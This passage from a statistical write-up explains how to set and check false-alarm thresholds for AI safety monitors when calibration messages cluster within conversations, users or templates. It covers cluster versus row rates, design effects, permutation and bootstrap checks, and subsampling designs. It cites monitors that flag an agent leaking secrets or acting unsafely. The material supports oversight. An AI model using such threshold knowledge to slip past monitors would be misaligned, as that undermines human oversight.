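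A new observation from the same series may depend on the calibration rows, though the direct dependence weakens as the gap between calibration and prediction grows. In an example with 50 calibration rows, a 90% target and positively correlated neighbours, Ramos and colleagues find that coverage of the next observation varies widely and falls below 85% more often than with independent rows. An operator who set a threshold on the early turns of one very long conversation and applied it to the next turn would face a similar problem.

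More recent work on time series gives bounds closer to the actual loss of coverage. Barber and Pananjady (2026), in *Predictive inference for time series*, bound the loss by a "switch coefficient", which measures how far dependence over time violates exchangeability. Their characterisation of coverage is sharp for a broad class of stationary series in which distant observations are nearly independent. It also applies to predictors that use past observations, such as a monitor that uses earlier turns to score a message.

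## Deciding what the threshold should guarantee

A target of "5% false alarms" can refer to several different rates. The coverage results so far concern a random message from a conversation outside the calibration set, with every message weighted equally. An operator may care more about conversations than messages, or about users whose earlier messages are already in the calibration set. The operator has to choose the rate before sampling, because it determines which rows to collect and how to weight them.

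### New and already sampled conversations

Lee and colleagues design their guarantee for a child from a new classroom. They call prediction for another child in a sampled classroom a "fundamentally different inference problem" and set it aside. The difference is clear in the model from *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018), where each group has its own distribution, drawn at random from a population of distributions. The analyst already has some draws from a sampled group's distribution, but has to allow for any distribution the population might supply when the group is new.

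In the earlier example of 50 conversations, each with 20 identical messages, a 5% target gave an average false-alarm rate of 5.9% for new conversations. The threshold was the 48th smallest of the 50 conversations' scores. If those same conversations continue and each keeps producing the same score, the monitor flags every further message in two of them and none in the other 48. The false-alarm rate then averages 4% across the 50 conversations, but is either 0% or 100% in each one.

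An average guarantee is therefore of little use to an individual user. To guarantee a rate for that user, the operator could calibrate on at least 19 of the user's own benign messages for a 5% target. Those messages would also have to be exchangeable with the next one, which is doubtful for successive turns of a conversation. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that a safety score may depend systematically on the step at which the monitor computes it.

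A monitor may also have scored the first few turns of a new conversation before it reaches the one it must judge. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) explains why the operator cannot simply add those turns to the calibration set. The calibration conversations are complete, but the number of turns seen in the current one depends on when the monitor makes its prediction. Swapping the current conversation with a complete one could change the joint distribution, so the conversations need not be exchangeable.

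Mallick and colleagues restore the symmetry by giving the partial group the size of a randomly chosen calibration group. Their proof assumes that a group's size is independent of its scores and that the rows of a group are independent draws from one distribution. Conversations can violate both assumptions.

Most deployed monitors process both new and familiar material, because existing users start new conversations and people repeat requests. Gao found overlap between the training and test data in a published split for predicting whether a model will refuse a request. Of the 969 test requests, 207 also appeared in the official training set, and 52 of those were in the part that Gao used for calibration. At a threshold set for 10% false alarms, the activation monitor's false alarm rate was 8.7% on all test requests and 6.4% on the 762 new ones. Only the 6.4% rate describes new requests, though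 some of the gap may be due to chance.

### Counting messages or conversations

Suppose the operator wants a rate for new conversations. The rate can give equal weight to every message or to every conversation. Let M be the number of benign messages in a randomly chosen conversation and R the share of them that the monitor flags. The two rates are:

- **Row rate:** E[MR]/E[M], the share of all benign messages that the monitor flags.
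- **Cluster rate:** E[R], the probability of a flag for a random message from a random conversation.

By the definition of covariance, E[MR] = E[M]E[R] + Cov(M, R). Dividing by E[M] gives

row rate − cluster rate = Cov(M, R)/E[M].

Noonan states the same identity for the whole score distribution, replacing R with the share of a conversation's scores below a cutoff. The gap can therefore change with the level of the threshold.

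For example, suppose 80% of conversations have two messages and a 1% flag rate, and the other 20% have 50 messages and a 5% flag rate. In 1,000 conversations, the expected counts are:

| Type of conversation | Conversations | Messages | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 800 | 1,600 | 16 |
| Long | 200 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 11,600 | 516 |

The row rate is 516/11,600, or about 4.4%. The cluster rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%. Dividing the covariance, 0.307, by the mean size, 11.6 messages, gives the difference of 2.6 percentage points.

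An operator who used the cluster rate to budget for reviewers would expect 209 alarms from these conversations and get 516. Collecting more conversations would make both estimates more precise but would not close the gap between 4.4% and 1.8%. A design effect cannot correct the gap either, because it only describes the spread around whichever rate the operator has chosen.

Medical statisticians call cluster size informative when it is associated with outcomes. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* distinguishes inference about "a typical member of a typical cluster" from inference about all members, and the two generally differ when size is informative. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* discusses trials whose clusters may be hospitals, and large hospitals can differ from small ones in staff experience or levels of care.

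Benign conversations could show the same pattern if, for instance, security researchers have long conversations full of suspicious-looking code. The covariance can also be negative. In Noonan's process-reward data, weighting questions equally instead of rows lowers coverage from 0.891 to 0.841, so a larger share of scores falls above the cutoff.

The gap equals the correlation between conversation length and flag rate, times the standard deviation of the flag rate, times the standard deviation of length divided by its mean. The choice of weighting therefore makes no difference if all conversations have the same length or the same flag rate, or if length and flag rate are uncorrelated. In the example, the correlation is 1 and the other two factors are 1.6 percentage points and 1.66.

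A monitor can itself make conversation length informative. If an earlier version ended each conversation at its first alarm, suspicious-looking conversations will be short in the log, with their later messages missing. Medical studies have a similar problem when patients die before later measurements, or when teeth have fallen out before a dental survey. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* therefore defines its targets for the cluster members that researchers observe. An operator who plans to let flagged conversations continue would need calibration data in which flagged conversations also continued.

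The simplest check is to compute the rate under both weightings. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* recommends this comparison after a case study of one trial, in which all differences above 10% between the two estimates were in the same direction. The comparison does not show whether a difference reflects a real association or chance. Blette, Kahan and colleagues (2025) have since developed formal tests in *Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials*. These tests are designed for trials, where cluster size may also change the effect of a treatment.

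For a monitor, the choice should depend on which effect of false alarms matters most. If each flag takes a reviewer the same time, the row rate measures the workload. If the operator wants to describe the experience of a typical conversation, the cluster rate fits better because it doesn't give long conversations more weight. Ordinary pooling of messages sets a threshold for the row rate, because a conversation of 50 messages enters the ranking 50 times. Lee and colleagues give each calibration conversation the same total weight, which sets a threshold for the cluster rate.

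Both rates are averages, so false alarms may still be concentrated in one kind of traffic. At Gao's 5% threshold for AgentDojo, the baseline monitor without access to activations raised false alarms in 2.7% of test cases overall but 14.3% of those involving Slack, though these percentages come from only two false alarms. An operator who needs a limit for every product or customer group would have to calibrate and test each one separately.

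### False alarms per message and per conversation

If one alarm is enough to interrupt a conversation, the relevant rate is the share of benign conversations with at least one alarm. The per-message rate does not determine this share. Gao shows that for conversations of n messages with a per-message rate p, the per-conversation rate lies between p and the smaller of np and 1. If the messages are independent, the per-conversation rate is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

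For a per-message rate of 1%, this gives:

| Messages per conversation | All flagged together or not at all | Independent messages | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 20 | 1% | 18.2% | 20% |
| 50 | 1% | 39.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% | 100% |

The false-alarm rate for 20-message conversations reaches its 20% maximum when no conversation contains more than one false alarm. Positive dependence within conversations usually lowers this rate by concentrating the alarms in fewer conversations. It can therefore reduce the number of conversations the monitor interrupts, even though it makes a pooled threshold less reliable.

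Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured both rates for a monitor that predicts whether an AI agent is about to leak a secret to another agent. The monitor scores each call to the agent's model, and Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in episodes where nobody asked for the secret. Raghav then applied this threshold to episodes where the agent faced repeated requests but never leaked. These episodes had a median of 23 scored calls, so about 69% of them would contain a flag if calls were independent, but only 59% did. Raghav attributes the difference to clustering of flags, although variation in episode length could explain part of it, because the 69% assumes that every episode has the median length.

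Limiting false alarms per episode can greatly reduce detection. With the 5% per-call threshold, Raghav's monitor caught 82% of leaking calls. With a stricter threshold that flagged only about one in twenty non-leaking episodes, it caught 21%. Raghav selected the stricter threshold on the test episodes to show the trade-off, so its false-alarm rate is not evidence about new data. When Raghav instead set the stricter threshold on the episodes used to train the monitor, it flagged 29% of non-leaking test episodes. Raghav recommends the 5% per-call threshold for sending single calls to review and the stricter one for halting an agent.

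Converting a per-conversation target into a per-message one requires knowing how the scores within a conversation depend on each other, which the operator doesn't know. To keep the false-alarm rate for 20-message conversations at 5%, the monitor could flag 5% of messages if all messages in a conversation always scored alike, but only about 0.26% if they were independent. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares two ways to control false alarms over a whole run of an image generator. The first is a Bonferroni correction, which divides alpha by the number of steps and calibrates each step separately. The second calibrates the highest score of each run. With 20 steps and a 5% target, the Bonferroni method needs at least 399 calibration runs for a finite threshold, while the second method needs 19.

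The operator also has to decide what counts as a benign conversation. Schirmer and colleagues label each whole sequence safe or unsafe, so an alarm on a harmless turn of an unsafe conversation does not count as a false alarm. In Gao's AgentDojo test, an alarm on a safe attempt counts as false even if another attempt at the same task was unsafe. Of the 82 test cases, 31 contained both safe and unsafe attempts. Gao also warns that the rate over a task's ten attempts does not estimate the rate for a single attempt, or for a system that stops at the first alarm.

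The false alarm rate per conversation also depends on conversation length. If conversations become longer after a product change, more of them will contain a false alarm, even if each message is as likely to be flagged as before. An operator who expects such a change needs calibration conversations of the new length.

In the earlier mix of short and long conversations, one threshold gave a row rate of 4.4% and a cluster rate of 1.8%. If flags within each conversation are independent, the same threshold gives about 20% of conversations at least one false alarm, because 92% of the long conversations contain one.

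### The independent unit

The unit of the guarantee can differ from the unit of independence. For instance, an operator may want to limit the share of messages that are flagged, but only the users in the data are independent of each other. Messages are grouped within conversations and conversations within users, much as SQuAD 2.0 groups questions within paragraphs and paragraphs within articles.

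If the operator chooses too low a level, the calculation omits some of the dependence. Suppose the calibration set has 50 users, each with four conversations of five messages, for 1,000 messages in all. Let the indicator correlation be 0.3 between messages in the same conversation and 0.1 between messages in different conversations of the same user. Each message has four others in its own conversation and 15 in the user's other conversations. Adding up the covariances as before gives these results for a 5% target:

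| Dependence included | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard deviation of the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within conversations only | 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 | 455 | 1.0 points |
| Also between a user's conversations | 1 + 4 × 0.3 + 15 × 0.1 = 3.7 | 270 | 1.3 points |

The limit on the average loss of coverage is also higher. With 200 independent conversations it would be 0.5 percentage points, but with 50 independent users it is 1.9.

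Econometricians face the same choice when they calculate standard errors. The simplest rule of thumb in *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) is to cluster at the coarsest feasible level. Clustering too finely makes the variance estimate inconsistent, so more data does not correct it. For a monitor, this means clustering at the coarsest level at which dependence is plausible, which would be the user if people return with similar requests.

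Near-duplicate prompts and shared templates can link rows that have different conversation and user identifiers. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a monitor that flags replies by text similarity. The monitor's threshold flagged none of the 192 benign calibration replies from either of two language models. On benign replies built from other request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 (7.8%) for one model and 69 of 192 (35.9%) for the other. An earlier test in which the calibration and test data shared templates produced no false alarms.

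If the 192 calibration replies had been independent draws from the test population, a threshold at or above their highest score would have a false-alarm rate below 1.6% with 95% confidence. The experiment shows that the number of replies can be a poor guide to performance on new templates. It does not show whether the templates or the formats caused the failure, because it changed both together. An operator who wants a guarantee for new templates should treat all prompts from one template, along with any edited copies, as a single cluster.

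As a similar precaution, Raghav kept related episodes, such as variants of the same starting episode, on the same side of every data split. But all six of Raghav's scenarios come from one task template. For a guarantee about new templates, this data set would count as a single cluster, and no statistical method could estimate from it how much templates vary.

Grouping the data at a higher level leaves fewer units. The 35 articles in SQuAD 2.0 are enough for a finite threshold under the marginal guarantee at 5%, but too few for 95% confidence that the fitted threshold meets the target. *Cluster-Robust Inference* reports that standard errors calculated from few clusters tend to be too small, sometimes much too small, so grouping at a higher level does not ensure a cautious estimate of the spread.

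*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) argues against clustering at a high level by default. Clustering at too aggregate a level can make standard errors unnecessarily large, even in large samples. The data alone cannot determine the right level, which depends partly on how the analyst drew the sample. As with the shuffled corpus, single messages drawn at random from last month's log support a guarantee for the rest of that log, even when some come from the same user. If the threshold is meant for people who were not in the log, the operator still needs to treat users as the unit.

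When the appropriate level leaves too few units, the operator can instead narrow the guarantee, for example to further questions drawn at random from the same 35 articles. The guarantee would then not cover a 36th article. This limit is easy to overlook in robot monitoring. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) bounds false alarms per run, assuming that calibration and test runs are exchangeable, but runs of unseen tasks are not available for calibration. For new tasks, the independent unit would be the task, no matter how many runs each task has.

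The table below lists the main options for the running example. If users contribute several similar conversations, the independent unit in the first three rows becomes the user instead of the conversation.

| Intended guarantee | Independent unit | Weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the share of benign messages that the monitor flags | Conversation | Every message equally |
| Limit the chance of a flag for a random message from a random conversation | Conversation | Every conversation equally, divided among its messages |
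| Limit the share of benign conversations with any alarm | Conversation, represented by its highest score | Every conversation equally |
| Limit the rate for a random message from a random new user | User | Every user equally, divided among their messages |
| Limit the rate on new prompt templates | Template, with edited copies included | Every template equally, or by expected traffic |
| Limit the rate for one known user | That user's conversations or messages, if they are exchangeable | Only that user's data |

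## Measuring dependence in a calibration set

An operator who has a pooled calibration set and has chosen the independent unit can estimate how strongly the rows cluster at the fitted threshold by counting the rows in each cluster that score at or below it. This requires no new data and no model of the scores.

### Counting rows below the threshold

For b clusters of m rows each and a target coverage of p, Noonan gives this procedure:

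1. Pool the n rows and fit the threshold in the usual way.
2. In each cluster j, count the rows at or below the threshold. Let Xⱼ be this count and X̄ the average count.
3. Compute v = Σ(Xⱼ − X̄)² / [m(b − 1)], which is the sample variance of the counts divided by the cluster size.
4. Divide v by p(1 − p), its approximate value for independent rows. The result is the estimated design effect, D.
5. Divide n by D to get the effective sample size. The estimated standard deviation of coverage is √(v/n).

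The indicator correlation is then (D − 1)/(m − 1). Counting the rows above the threshold instead gives the same variance and is quicker by hand, because fewer rows are above it.

Suppose an operator has ten conversations of five benign messages and permits a false-alarm rate of 10%. The rank is k = ceil(51 × 0.9) = 46, which leaves four messages above the threshold. Three of them come from one conversation and the fourth from another:

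| Number of conversations | Messages at or below the threshold in each | Difference from the average of 4.6 | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 0.4 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 4 | −0.6 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 2 | −2.6 | 6.76 |
| Total: 10 | | | 8.40 |

This gives v = 8.40/(5 × 9) = 0.187 and D = 0.187/0.09 = 2.07. The 50 messages are equivalent to about 24 independent ones, and the indicator correlation is 0.27. The estimated standard deviation of coverage is 6.1 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for 50 independent messages.

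With so few conversations, the result depends heavily on which conversations four messages come from. If they came from four different conversations, the design effect would be 0.59 and the effective sample size 84, more than the number of rows. If they all came from one conversation, the design effect would be 3.56 and the effective sample size 14.

Noonan proves that v converges to the correct value as the number of equal-sized clusters grows, even though the same rows determine both the threshold and the counts. Like the variance theorem, the proof gives no minimum number of clusters. Medical trials that randomise whole hospitals or villages have the same difficulty. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* warns that estimates of within-cluster correlation are often very imprecise with few clusters.

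Companies that run online experiments already use threshold counts of this kind. *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018) describes a method from Microsoft's testing platform for calculating the uncertainty of quantiles without repeated simulation or an estimate of the score density. *Privacy-preserving Quantile Treatment Effect Estimation for Randomized Controlled Trials* (Yao, Li and Lu, 2024) also marks each observation as above or below the sample quantile, works out the uncertainty in ranks, and then converts it back to the original units.

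### Clusters of unequal size

Real conversations differ in length, so the average count is no longer the right comparison for each cluster. If cluster j has mⱼ rows and p̂ is the share of all rows at or below the threshold, Noonan suggests

v = b/(b − 1) × (1/n) × Σ(Xⱼ − mⱼp̂)².

Each term compares a cluster's count with the count expected from its size. If the threshold flags 5% of all rows, a conversation of 20 messages is expected to have one flag. If it has four, it adds 9 to the sum. A conversation of two messages with no flags adds 0.01. The formula reduces to the earlier one when all clusters have the same size, but the convergence proof does not cover clusters of unequal size.

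An operator who has an estimate of the indicator correlation ρ can instead calculate the design effect from it. The cluster size in the calculation should then be the size-biased mean,

m̃ = Σmⱼ² / Σmⱼ,

which gives D = 1 + (m̃ − 1)ρ. This is the average cluster size from the point of view of a randomly chosen row. It equals the ordinary mean times 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their mean. Large clusters count for more because the extra variance comes from pairs of rows in the same cluster, and a cluster of 16 rows has 120 pairs while a cluster of two has one.

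Noonan simulated normally distributed scores with an indicator correlation of 0.5 at the 90% level, using 60,000 calibration sets for each mix of sizes:

| Cluster sizes | Mean size | Size-biased mean | Simulated standard deviation of coverage | Prediction from size-biased mean | Prediction from plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.39 points | 3.35 points | 3.35 points |
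| 3 to 5 | 3.98 | 4.15 | 3.44 points | 3.41 points | 3.36 points |
| 1, 2, 4 and 9 | 4.00 | 6.38 | 3.97 points | 3.91 points | 3.22 points |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 | 3.76 | 8.53 | 4.67 points | 4.66 points | 3.30 points |

The last mix has 50 clusters, of which 20 have a single row and only four have 16 rows. For this mix, using the plain mean cluster size understates the standard deviation by 29%, while using the size-biased mean is almost exact. When cluster sizes are between 3 and 5, the choice of mean makes little difference.

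In the simulation, cluster size is unrelated to the scores, and the indicator correlation is the same in every cluster. Real data may not satisfy these conditions. Deng and colleagues give the formula for the variance of an average when clusters are the same size, but say that it has limited practical value because clusters differ in both size and distribution.

### Shuffling labels and resampling clusters

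A permutation check tests whether chance alone could produce the estimated dependence. The operator repeatedly shuffles the cluster labels among the rows, keeping the cluster sizes fixed, and recalculates the design effect each time. Shuffling the labels does not change the pooled scores, so the threshold stays the same.

The example with ten conversations is small enough for an exact calculation. Four flagged messages can be placed among 50 positions in 230,300 ways. In 4,500 of these, three flagged messages share a conversation and the fourth is elsewhere, and in 50, all four share a conversation. A random shuffle therefore gives a design effect of 2.07 or more with probability 4,550/230,300, or about 2%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

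The shuffled design effects average 0.83 in this example. Most of the difference from 1 is because the conformal rank leaves 8% of the calibration messages above the threshold, while p(1 − p) uses the 10% target. So in a small calibration set, the shuffled values are a better baseline than 1. But a large p-value from ten conversations would be weak evidence of independence, because the test can easily miss moderate dependence.

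The operator can use a cluster bootstrap to gauge how uncertain the estimate is. Each repetition draws b clusters with replacement, keeps all rows of each drawn cluster, refits the threshold and repeats the counts. The spread of the design effects across repetitions indicates the uncertainty. The operator can also record the share of the original rows at or below each refitted threshold. The standard deviation of these shares estimates the spread of coverage without the formula.

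Resampling whole clusters preserves the dependence within them, whereas resampling single rows would destroy it and give roughly the answer for independent data. But resampling whole clusters cannot make up for a lack of clusters. With ten conversations, about 35% of bootstrap samples (0.9¹⁰) omit the conversation that supplied three of the four flags. Noonan warns that few clusters, uneven sizes and rare flags can make the results unstable, and that the bootstrap may not be valid for every form of dependence.

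### Score correlation and indicator correlation

The within-cluster correlation of the scores, which many statistical packages report, gives the correct design effect for the variance of an average score. For a threshold, the resulting design effect can be too large or too small, because what matters is which side of the threshold each row falls on.

Noonan shows this with clusters of two rows. Let U be a random number between 0 and 1. With probability 1/2, both rows have the score U. Otherwise, one row has the score U and the other has 1 − U. The score correlation is 1 for the identical pairs and −1 for the mirrored pairs, so it is 0 overall.

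At the 90% level, the calculation for the marks is different:

- Both rows of an identical pair fall at or below 0.9 with probability 0.9.
- Both rows of a mirrored pair do so only if U is between 0.1 and 0.9, which has probability 0.8.
- The overall probability is therefore 0.85, compared with 0.81 for independent rows.

The indicator correlation is (0.85 − 0.81)/(0.9 × 0.1) = 4/9, and the design effect is 13/9, or about 1.44. An analyst who used the score correlation would calculate a design effect of 1 and miss the 44% increase in variance. The variance increases because half of the flagged rows have a flagged partner, whereas only 10% would if rows were independent.

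Changing the share of identical pairs gives other mismatches at the 90% level:

| Share of identical pairs | Score correlation | Indicator correlation | Correct design effect | Design effect from score correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1.72 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.44 | 1.44 | 1.00 |
| 30% | −0.40 | 0.22 | 1.22 | 0.60 |

When 30% of pairs are identical, clustering reduces the effective sample size by 18%, even though the score correlation suggests that clustering makes the data more informative.

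With normally distributed scores, the error is in the opposite direction. In the earlier simulation with a score correlation of 0.6, using that correlation would give an effective sample size of 71 instead of 102, and a predicted standard deviation of coverage of 3.5 percentage points instead of the simulated 3.0.

In a real example, Noonan scored the SQuAD 2.0 development questions by how strongly a question-answering model favored "no answer" over its best answer. The estimated correlation between scores within a paragraph was −0.003. When the scores were converted to indicators by thresholding at the 90th percentile, the correlation was 0.064, while 95% of shuffles gave a value below 0.0074.

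With about ten questions per paragraph, a correlation of 0.064 would mean a design effect of roughly 1.6. Noonan does not convert it into an effective sample size, because multiple paragraphs come from the same article. The comparison shows that scores can have a correlation near zero and still be dependent at the threshold.

A formula for normal distributions does not reliably convert score correlations into indicator correlations. Noonan tried it on blood tests from 14,705 adults in NHANES, a US health survey that divides its participants into groups. The predicted indicator correlations ranged from 0.39 to 7.03 times the measured ones. Potassium and bilirubin had similar score correlations, 0.104 and 0.114, but their indicator correlations at the 90% level were 0.045 and 0.013. These results are unweighted and cover only selected substances, so they don't show how common the problem is.

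Rows can be dependent even when their indicator correlation is exactly zero. Suppose the two scores are identical in a third of the pairs and mirrored in the rest. The indicator correlation at the 2/3 level is then zero. If an operator calibrates on one such pair with alpha = 1/3, the threshold is the higher of the two scores, and its coverage is at most 1/2 with probability 1/6, compared with 1/4 for two independent rows. The effective sample size describes approximate variance, and putting it into the Beta formula gives neither an exact distribution nor a guarantee.

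### Why effective sample size depends on the level

Moving the threshold changes which rows fall on the same side, so one calibration set can have a different effective sample size at each level. Similarly, the within-cluster correlation of a binary outcome in a medical trial depends on how common the outcome is, so *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* recommends estimating the correlation separately in each treatment arm.

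With 50 clusters of four normally distributed scores and a within-cluster correlation of 0.6, the indicator correlation falls from 0.32 at the 90% level to 0.27 at 95% and 0.18 at 99%. The effective sample size therefore rises from 102 to 110 and then 130.

Noonan measured the effect on CoNLL-2003, English news text in which annotators marked the names of people, places and organisations. The experiment uses the score and model from *PASC* (Kotte, 2026), a method for calibrating language-processing pipelines. Each sentence's score is one minus the model's probability for its predicted label at the entity word where the model is least certain. Kotte calibrates on 1,000 examples but does not say whether the sentences were drawn individually or in whole documents.

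Noonan scored all 14,041 training sentences and grouped them into their 946 documents. The documents have between 3 and 197 sentences, with a mean of 14.8 and a size-biased mean of 26.4. Noonan treated these sentences as the whole population and drew calibration sets from it in two ways, 4,000 times each. The first was to draw about 1,000 sentences independently. The second was to draw whole documents, stopping before the total exceeded 1,000 sentences, or about 67 documents of mean length.

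Every calibration set gave a conformal threshold, and the full population gave that threshold's exact coverage. Dividing p(1 − p) by the variance of coverage then gave a measured effective sample size:

| Target coverage | Indicator correlation | Design effect | Effective size, single sentences | Effective size, whole documents (95% band) | Predicted for whole documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
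| 50% | 0.135 | 4.42 | 1,002 | 217 (208–227) | 217 |
| 80% | 0.083 | 3.09 | 1,014 | 326 (312–341) | 311 |
| 90% | 0.037 | 1.95 | 1,019 | 485 (465–507) | 497 |
| 95% | 0.027 | 1.69 | 1,000 | 621 (595–649) | 575 |

Sampling whole documents cuts the effective sample size by a factor of 4.6 at the median but only 1.6 at the 95% level. The sentence draws give values close to 1,000, as they should if the simulation is correct. All four correlations are far above those from shuffled document labels, by a factor of 34 at the median and 6.3 at the 95% level.

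The predictions in the last column, which use the counts for unequal clusters, are within 8% of the measurements. An analysis-of-variance estimate, which compares variation between and within documents, does worse here. It gives correlations of 0.063 at the 90% level and 0.050 at the 95% level, so the predicted effective sizes of 372 and 428 are 23% and 31% too low. The two methods weight documents differently, which matters when some documents are more internally correlated than others. One corpus is not enough to tell which method is better in general, but counts have the advantage of estimating the required variance directly.

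The experiment has two limits. First, cluster size is weakly related to the scores at the 50% and 80% levels, where longer documents tend to have a larger share of sentences below the threshold, with rank correlations of about 0.15. There is little sign of this at 90% and 95%. Second, the model's developers fine-tuned it on CoNLL-2003, so its scores on training sentences may cluster differently from its scores on new text.

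### Dependence in the far tail

Whether clustering becomes harmless at strict thresholds, as the CoNLL results might suggest, depends on whether the highest scores tend to occur in the same clusters. The upper tail-dependence coefficient, λ, is the limit of the probability that one row exceeds a level given that another row in its cluster does, as that level approaches 100%. Noonan shows that if this limit exists, the indicator correlation approaches λ, so the design effect for equal-sized clusters approaches 1 + (m − 1)λ.

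Normally distributed scores have λ = 0 unless they are perfectly correlated, so the extra variance from clustering disappears as the level approaches 100%. But if two rows are identical with probability 0.3 and independent otherwise, the indicator correlation is 0.3 at every level. For clusters of 20 such rows, the design effect is 6.7 at both the 90% and the 99.9% level.

Dependence can increase towards the tail. In the equal mixture of identical and mirrored pairs, λ is 0.5, and the indicator correlation rises from 0.44 at the 90% level to 0.47 at 95% and 0.49 at 99%. The correlation at lower levels can therefore be smaller than λ.

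A monitor could show the same pattern if its highest-scoring benign messages were near-copies from a few conversations, such as messages that quote the same code. An operator therefore needs to measure dependence at the threshold in use rather than extrapolate from a lower one.

At very strict levels this measurement is difficult, because few calibration rows lie above the threshold. A high effective sample size does not solve the problem, since the false-alarm rate itself is small. The standard deviation of coverage in the CoNLL experiment shows this for whole-document sampling:

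| False-alarm target | Effective sample size | Standard deviation of the false-alarm rate | Standard deviation relative to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 217 | 3.4 points | 7% |
| 20% | 326 | 2.2 points | 11% |
| 10% | 485 | 1.4 points | 14% |
| 5% | 621 | 0.9 points | 17% |

The effective sample size nearly triples from the first row to the last, but the relative error more than doubles. In the example with normal scores, an effective sample size of 130 at the 99% level means a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points around a false-alarm rate of 1%. An operator who reports an effective sample size should also report its level, the number of clusters, their sizes and the number of flagged rows.

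### Ties and proxy scores in process-reward data

Process reward models rate the intermediate steps of a language model's reasoning. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, calibrate these ratings against the chance that a partial solution leads to a correct answer. They sampled eight solutions to each of 500 mathematics questions and generated eight continuations from every prefix of each solution. The share of correct continuations estimates the prefix's chance of success. This estimate can take only nine values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/8.

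Noonan used 25,028 of these prefixes, with the question as the cluster. Each question has 8 to 135 prefixes, with a mean of 50.1 and a size-biased mean of 61.3. The indicator correlation near the 90% level is 0.495, so the predicted design effect is 1 + 60.3 × 0.495 = 30.8. This would multiply the standard deviation of coverage by √30.8 = 5.55 and reduce the effective sample size to 812.

To measure the increase, Noonan added a small random number to every success estimate, which broke the ties without changing the order of the nine values. Bootstrapping whole questions then gave coverage between 87.6% and 90.5% in the middle 90% of repetitions, compared with 88.8% to 89.4% when rows were resampled independently. The ratio of the standard deviations was 4.46, so the effective sample size was about 1,300 instead of the predicted 812.

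A likely reason for the difference is that the prediction assumes cluster size and scores are unrelated, while questions with more prefixes have lower success estimates (rank correlation −0.42). On synthetic data with the same cluster sizes but no such relationship, the predicted inflation was 0.98 times the measured inflation. On the real data, the ratio was 1.24 for all questions and 1.05 for questions with 40 to 60 prefixes. Restricting the sizes may also change other features of the data, so Noonan does not claim to have identified the only cause.

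Ties change the result much more. Without the added random numbers, resampling whole questions increased the standard deviation by a factor of only 1.09. The threshold must then equal one of the nine values, and coverage took only five values in 8,000 bootstrap repetitions. If the target lies close to one of the jumps, a small sampling error can move the threshold to the next value under either design. This probably explains why the two standard deviations were so similar.

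Language-model judges that rate messages from 1 to 10 produce the same kind of ties. An operator can break the ties with random numbers, but must then randomise the ratings of new messages in the same way. The measured spread applies to that randomised monitor, not to one that compares the original ratings with a threshold.

Coverage in these data also depends on the weighting. Giving each question equal weight, instead of each prefix, moves coverage by 5.0 percentage points, as described earlier. The middle 90% of bootstrap results spans only 2.9 points, so choosing the wrong target would affect coverage more than the usual variation between calibration sets does.

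These figures don't describe the coverage of the system that Park and colleagues built, because its conformal procedure uses a different score, the model's predicted lower bound on the chance of success minus the estimated chance. The public data contain the estimated chance but not the difference. Subtraction could remove much of what prefixes from one question have in common if the model predicted each question's difficulty well, but the differences could be strongly correlated within a question if the model made the same mistake on every prefix.

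The subtraction also reverses the order of prefixes with the same prediction. A higher difference means a lower chance of success, so the upper tail of the original score can contain prefixes from the lower end of the public data. Two-thirds of the public values are exactly zero, but the differences for those prefixes vary with the model's predictions. The proxy therefore does not show how large the design effect is for the original score, or whether reweighting would raise or lower its coverage.

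## Calibration designs that restore the guarantee

To restore the conformal guarantee, the operator has to change which rows enter the calibration, how much weight each row carries, or what counts as one score. Measuring the dependence in the calibration set only shows how far to trust a pooled threshold.

### Hierarchical exchangeability

Most of the designs rely on hierarchical exchangeability, the symmetry in the earlier example of pupils and classrooms. The formal definition covers b + 1 clusters: the b calibration clusters and the one that will supply the new row. Lee and colleagues require two conditions:

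1. Reordering the b + 1 clusters leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged.
2. Given the number of rows in a cluster, reordering those rows leaves the joint distribution unchanged.

Clusters drawn independently from one population satisfy the first condition. The second holds if, for example, the rows in each cluster are independent draws from that cluster's own distribution. Clusters keep their sizes when they swap places, so the definition allows long conversations to have different scores from short ones.

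The scores inherit both conditions if the operator fixes the scoring model before calibration. The operator therefore has to split the data by cluster, so that no conversation supplies both training and calibration messages. *Design-based conformal prediction* (Wieczorek, 2023) gives similar advice for survey data, because a simple random split can produce a calibration set that doesn't reflect the sampling design.

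### One random row per cluster

The simplest valid design comes from Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, who call it "subsampling once" in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*:

1. Draw one row uniformly at random from each of the b clusters and discard the rest.
2. Sort the b remaining scores.
3. Use the score of rank ceil((b + 1)(1 − alpha)) as the threshold, or infinity if this rank exceeds b.

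Pooling failed because two calibration rows could share a conversation while the new row came from another. After subsampling, each conversation, including the new one, contributes exactly one row. Swapping two rows is then the same as swapping two conversations, which does not change the joint distribution. The ordinary rank proof therefore applies, and average coverage is at least 1 − alpha.

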